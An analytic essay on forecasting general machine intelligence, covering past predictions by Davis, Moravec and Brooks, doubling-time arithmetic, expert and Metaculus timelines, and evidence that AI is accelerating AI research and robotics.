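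Bird recognition started improving again after its plateau. By the early 2020s, programs correctly named more than 90% of birds on a standard test with 200 species, which is harder than sorting them into broad groups. Scores on the event test rose more slowly. In 2020 Ying Lin and colleagues reported a score of about 57% for assigning roles in a standard collection of news events. The set-ups may differ, but a gain of 18 points in roughly a decade is much closer to what Davis expected. People who label such articles also disagree about the roles, which limits how high any program can score.

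Davis also listed questions that no program could answer:

- Is there ever a lunar eclipse one day and a solar eclipse the next?
- If milk from a bottle overflows a pitcher, which of the two is bigger?
- If bleach may have got into a glass of milk, is it safe to drink the milk while avoiding the bleach?

The answer to the first question is no, because a lunar eclipse needs a full moon and a solar eclipse needs a new moon, and the two are about two weeks apart. After GPT-3 appeared, Davis still thought that such astronomy questions might stay difficult for years or decades. Leading language models now answer all three easily. They can also answer questions about films and short stories, a task he had thought too hard even to attempt as a research project.

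Davis wrote the essay in May 2012. That autumn, AlexNet raised accuracy in the main image-recognition contest from 74% to 85%, more than his threshold for a spectacular gain. Speech recognition had already begun to improve again after a plateau.

Progress can also look flat because data are missing. In 2010 Robert Fortner claimed that speech recognition had "flat-lined in 2001". Econlib (2010), an economics blog, quoted the claim and called it silly to expect a simulated brain as soon as a computer has as many logic gates as the brain has neurons. A reader, Mark Bahner, pointed out that the curve Fortner chose ended in 2002. Another curve in the same chart showed improvement until 2004. Progress did slow after 2004, but Fortner's chart could not have shown it.

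Davis was unusually open about how little his evidence could support. He wrote that "the present does not give very good information about the future", and that a conceptual breakthrough might transform the field. He saw little reason to believe that the limits would last another couple of decades, and even less to believe that they would not. His weakest claim in hindsight was that computing power, large datasets and incremental advances were very unlikely to bring radical change. Whether it was wrong depends partly on whether the transformer was an incremental advance or the kind of breakthrough he had allowed for.

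### The same standard for both

Forecasts for hardware and for slower fields both divide the remaining distance by the rate of progress, and in both the distance was mostly guesswork. But a wrong guess matters far less when progress is exponential. If hardware improves by 49% a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by less than six years. In Hanson's calculation, cutting the share already covered to a tenth raises the forecast from 180 years to 1,980. Moravec could therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still predict the right decade for the hardware.

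That advantage applies only to predicting when the hardware arrives. Moravec's forecast did not explain why language would come so long before skilled manipulation, apart from his view that some skills need more computing than others. By about 2025, $1,000 bought the computing power he had estimated for a human brain. Computers could then converse fluently and get expert scores on exams, but robots could not reliably tidy a living room. His forecast did well for language but is so far failing for "humanlike robots", the phrase he used for what the hardware would make possible in the 2020s.

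Forecasters from slow-moving fields did better on robots. Dollar judged that robots' grasping was far behind AI's use of language, and Brooks was right that robot hands had barely changed in forty years. They went wrong where they assumed that a slow period meant progress would always be slow. Brooks also said he was "supremely confident" that an AI would need more than fifty years to meet the requirements for an MIT degree, explicitly excluding the swimming test. Only eight years have passed and no AI has attempted the whole degree, but the written exams no longer look like the obstacle.

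## What do the rates imply about when general machine intelligence arrives?

Anyone who forecasts when general machine intelligence will arrive has to decide whether the definition includes physical work. Brooks's forecast about an MIT degree left out the swimming test, the one requirement that obviously needs a body. If a machine must be able to mend a pipe and change a bandage as well as draft a contract, the date will probably depend on progress in robot control. If work done at a computer is enough, robots could stay clumsy for decades without delaying it.

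Suppose a definition requires several abilities, and that each one is N doublings short of human level and doubles every d months. The definition is met when the last of them is ready:

months to arrival = the largest value of N × d

If language and manipulation each needed five more doublings (an invented number), at 4 months per doubling for language and 20 for manipulation, general machine intelligence would be 100 months away, because manipulation would take that long. Cutting the doubling time for language to two months would not shorten the wait. If the definition covered only computer work, the same measurements would give 20 months.

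The forecast date also depends on how many abilities general machine intelligence is said to require. If ten abilities each have a 90% chance of being ready by 2040 and develop independently, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they all depend on the same advance, the chance stays at 90%. Real abilities fall between these two cases, since better general-purpose models also improved robot control in 2026. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every ability and still give very different dates if one definition requires all of them and the other requires only most.

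### Expert and public forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines general machine intelligence by non-physical work alone. The machine must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely most of the panel was to agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer in both groups was 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

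Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. If the two expert answers are multiplied, the chance of such a system by 2050 is only 40%. The experts gave a 75% conditional chance by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. (This is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.)

Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast events, has two questions about general AI, and each requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests. The easier one, from Anthony (2020), concerns "weakly general" AI and uses a typed Turing test, a set of pronoun puzzles, the mathematics section of the SAT and an old Atari game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has harder tests. Judges get two hours to tell the machine from a human, using pictures and sound as well as text. The system must also answer exam questions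 in 57 subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions.

In October 2025 the forecasts for the two questions were August 2027 and October 2033. By 15 March 2026 the forecast for the harder question had moved to September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on the same criteria, has an expected date of 2036. That date is an average, so a few very late guesses can make it later.

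| Forecast | Physical work? | When people answered | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | No | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | No | October 2025 | August 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes, the model car | March 2026 | September 2032 |

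If the slowest ability determines the date, forecasts should be latest where the definition includes a robot. Within Metaculus they are, by about six years in October 2025, although the longer Turing test probably accounts for some of that gap. But the Metaculus forecast that requires a robot is also some 15 years earlier than the panel's forecasts, which don't require one. Part of this difference may be because the forecasters are different people, and the rest is probably because the panel's definitions are harder to meet. A company could spend months preparing for a single demonstration with one model car, but it couldn't use the same shortcut to outperform about nine in ten professionals in every desk occupation.

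So a date means little without its definition, and even with one the uncertainty is large. In late October 2025, the middle half of forecasts for Barnett's question ran from October 2028 to June 2045. The panel's experts gave AI a 35% chance, on average, of having at least as great an impact as agriculture by 2040, yet their other answers imply only about a 20% chance of a system that meets the definition by 2039. Some of that gap may come from comparing an average with a median, but many of the experts seem to expect AI to transform society before it can do every desk job.

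### What happens if a rate changes

Most dates also depend on the assumption that the current rate will hold. An ability that needs ten doublings at 20 months each takes 200 months, or nearly 17 years. If its doubling time falls to 4 months after the first year, it takes about 50 months. It completes 12/20, or 0.6, of a doubling in the first 12 months, and the other 9.4 doublings take 37.6 months.

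With an old doubling time d₁, a new one d₂ and a change after t months, the general formula for N doublings is:

total months = t + (N − t/d₁) × d₂

If the pace changes after five years instead of one, the total is 60 months plus seven doublings at 4 months each, or 88 months. Each month's delay in the change adds 0.8 months to the total. Misjudging the distance matters less at the faster pace. If the ability were four times further away than expected, it would need two more doublings, which would add 40 months at the old pace and 8 at the new one.

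These rates are plausible, since METR found doubling times of about 20 months for Tesla's driving system and about four months for recent software models. A forecaster who thinks the change is as likely as not should answer "about 50 months or about 200" rather than give the average of 125 months, which neither case supports.

Software has already gone through a smaller change of this kind. *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months for models released in 2025, down from the original seven, and describes a scenario in which growth returns to the earlier pace by the end of 2026.

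The panel's forecasts for the same test show how much such assumptions matter. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest software tasks that a model could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is close to the seven-month trend. But the median date for reaching eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes only 1.2 doublings, so the experts' answers imply that the doubling time would suddenly stretch to almost two and a half years or more. (The superforecasters said 2028.)

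The first of those forecasts was out of date almost at once. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. From there, reaching eight hours would take less than ten months at the seven-month pace and less than five at the faster one. Progress could slow, and METR's test has become unreliable for the strongest models, but nothing in the record up to then pointed to a slowdown sharp enough to make that forecast right. The experts' caution about software is a reason to treat their 2050 date with some suspicion.

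### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, could change several rates at once. The best evidence is METR's estimate, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

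The public data support a speed-up but don't establish its exact size. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

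The case for a sustained acceleration also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the public releases alone could be read as a single jump, at Mythos, in an otherwise steady trend. Before METR's investigation, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) had similarly suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos. Anthropic's internal models make a one-off jump less plausible. METR ruled out faster growth in compute, but it was much less sure that AI caused the speed-up, especially the first part in late 2025.

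As of October, Google's evidence suggested the opposite. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one heading that reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and another that says some parts of the research are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Seven weeks after Argon's release, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists designing models, generating training data and debugging among the tasks that AI now assists with.

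These statements are hard to fully reconcile. AI could have become more useful after October, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that it helps with parts of the work, which the report also acknowledged. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of the rate of improvement, because the versions differ in speed and depth and may not be four successive advances. The October report is better evidence than the interview because it formally assesses the question, but it is also older.

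Part of the disagreement is about what has sped up. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies more than a doubling of each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Research output would grow less than the amount of code because researchers also have to think, read and wait for results. If it grows as the amount of code raised to the power a, then eight times the code gives 8^a times the research, which is a doubling at a = 1/3. Kwa stresses that the conclusion is personal and that others at METR disagree. I expect them to dispute the assumption about conciseness, since AI can easily write more lines than a task needs.

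Original research is harder to speed up than coding. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. The test covered only one method, so it shows a weakness but doesn't measure it precisely.

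How much this affects the expected dates depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Anthropic counts acceleration as "dramatic" once progress reaches twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that the company has already crossed this threshold, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

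A simplified version shows how such a short time can come out. Anthropic has made about two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in the past 12 months. If the next two years' worth took 6 months, the next 3 and so on, the total would be:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

On paper, that means unlimited progress within a year. If each step instead took 90% as long as the one before, reaching that point would take nine years. If each took just as long as the last, progress would stay at twice the old pace. A single measured doubling is not enough to tell which case applies.

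Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson finds the first link much stronger than expected. The second is less certain, because researchers have to test ideas on chips, and extra ideas help little once all the chips are in use. A twofold speed-up without an obvious shortage of compute rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit, but a shortage could still come later. Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

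### Physical trials, factories and money

AI can help robotics by writing control software, building simulations and steering robots to produce training data, but it can't speed up the physical events in a trial, such as an object falling. Suppose a robotics project spends 60% of its time on design and programming and 40% on physical trials. If AI makes design and programming ten times faster and the trials take as long as before, the project takes 46% of the original time (6% + 40%), a 2.2-fold speed-up. Even if design and programming took no time, the speed-up would be only 2.5-fold.

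More robots can shorten the trials. At two minutes an attempt, a thousand robots make a million attempts in about 33 hours, and at $130,000 each they cost $130 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. With ten times as many robots and programming ten times faster, the whole project in the example would run ten times faster. But some tests can't be shortened by adding robots. To find out whether a mechanical hand lasts three years in a kitchen, engineers need either three years or a trustworthy way to simulate wear. Robotics lacks durable hands, so this could cause a significant delay.

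The capacity to manufacture robots matters only for some definitions. One robot is enough to assemble Barnett's model car, but replacing a large share of manual labour would take a great many. If shipments of humanoids started at 38,000 a year and doubled annually, they would take more than 11 years to reach 100 million a year, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world makes annually. Money similarly constrains computing, because spending on training runs can't keep growing at its recent pace far into the 2030s. A slowdown in spending would lengthen doubling times just when some forecasts assume they will shrink.

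### Institutions and open-ended work

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For example, AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, partly for safety and partly because of regulation. They think such limits can change, and want researchers to ask how trials could become faster. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

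Kapoor and colleagues also claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. One plausible reason for the gap, which Newsroom America summarises from *MIT Technology Review*, is that training by trial and reward works poorly when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. If that is right, rates measured on software and mathematics will give dates that are too early for management, research and much other work.

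The best reply is that AI could speed up its own development while most institutions are still deciding how to use it. A laboratory can use a new model on its own code the same day, without going through the hospitals and regulators that a drug must. Many of the laboratory's goals, such as lower prediction error for the same compute, are also easy to check. The resulting models might then be good enough at open-ended work to close the gap. Cotra's extrapolation shows how little time that could take if the gains compound.

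This reply is strong against the claim about institutions if the date in question is when a capable machine first exists, but much weaker if it is when machines do most of the work. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, yet six years after the service opened to the public they cover only parts of 14 cities.

The evidence on open-ended work is less favourable to the reply. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect it, and the failed attempt to invent a training method also fits their view. But open-ended ability is improving too, even if it is falling further behind ability on well-specified tasks. METR's staff rated the newest models' evaluation designs higher than those from a year earlier, though nobody has yet measured a doubling time for open-ended ability.
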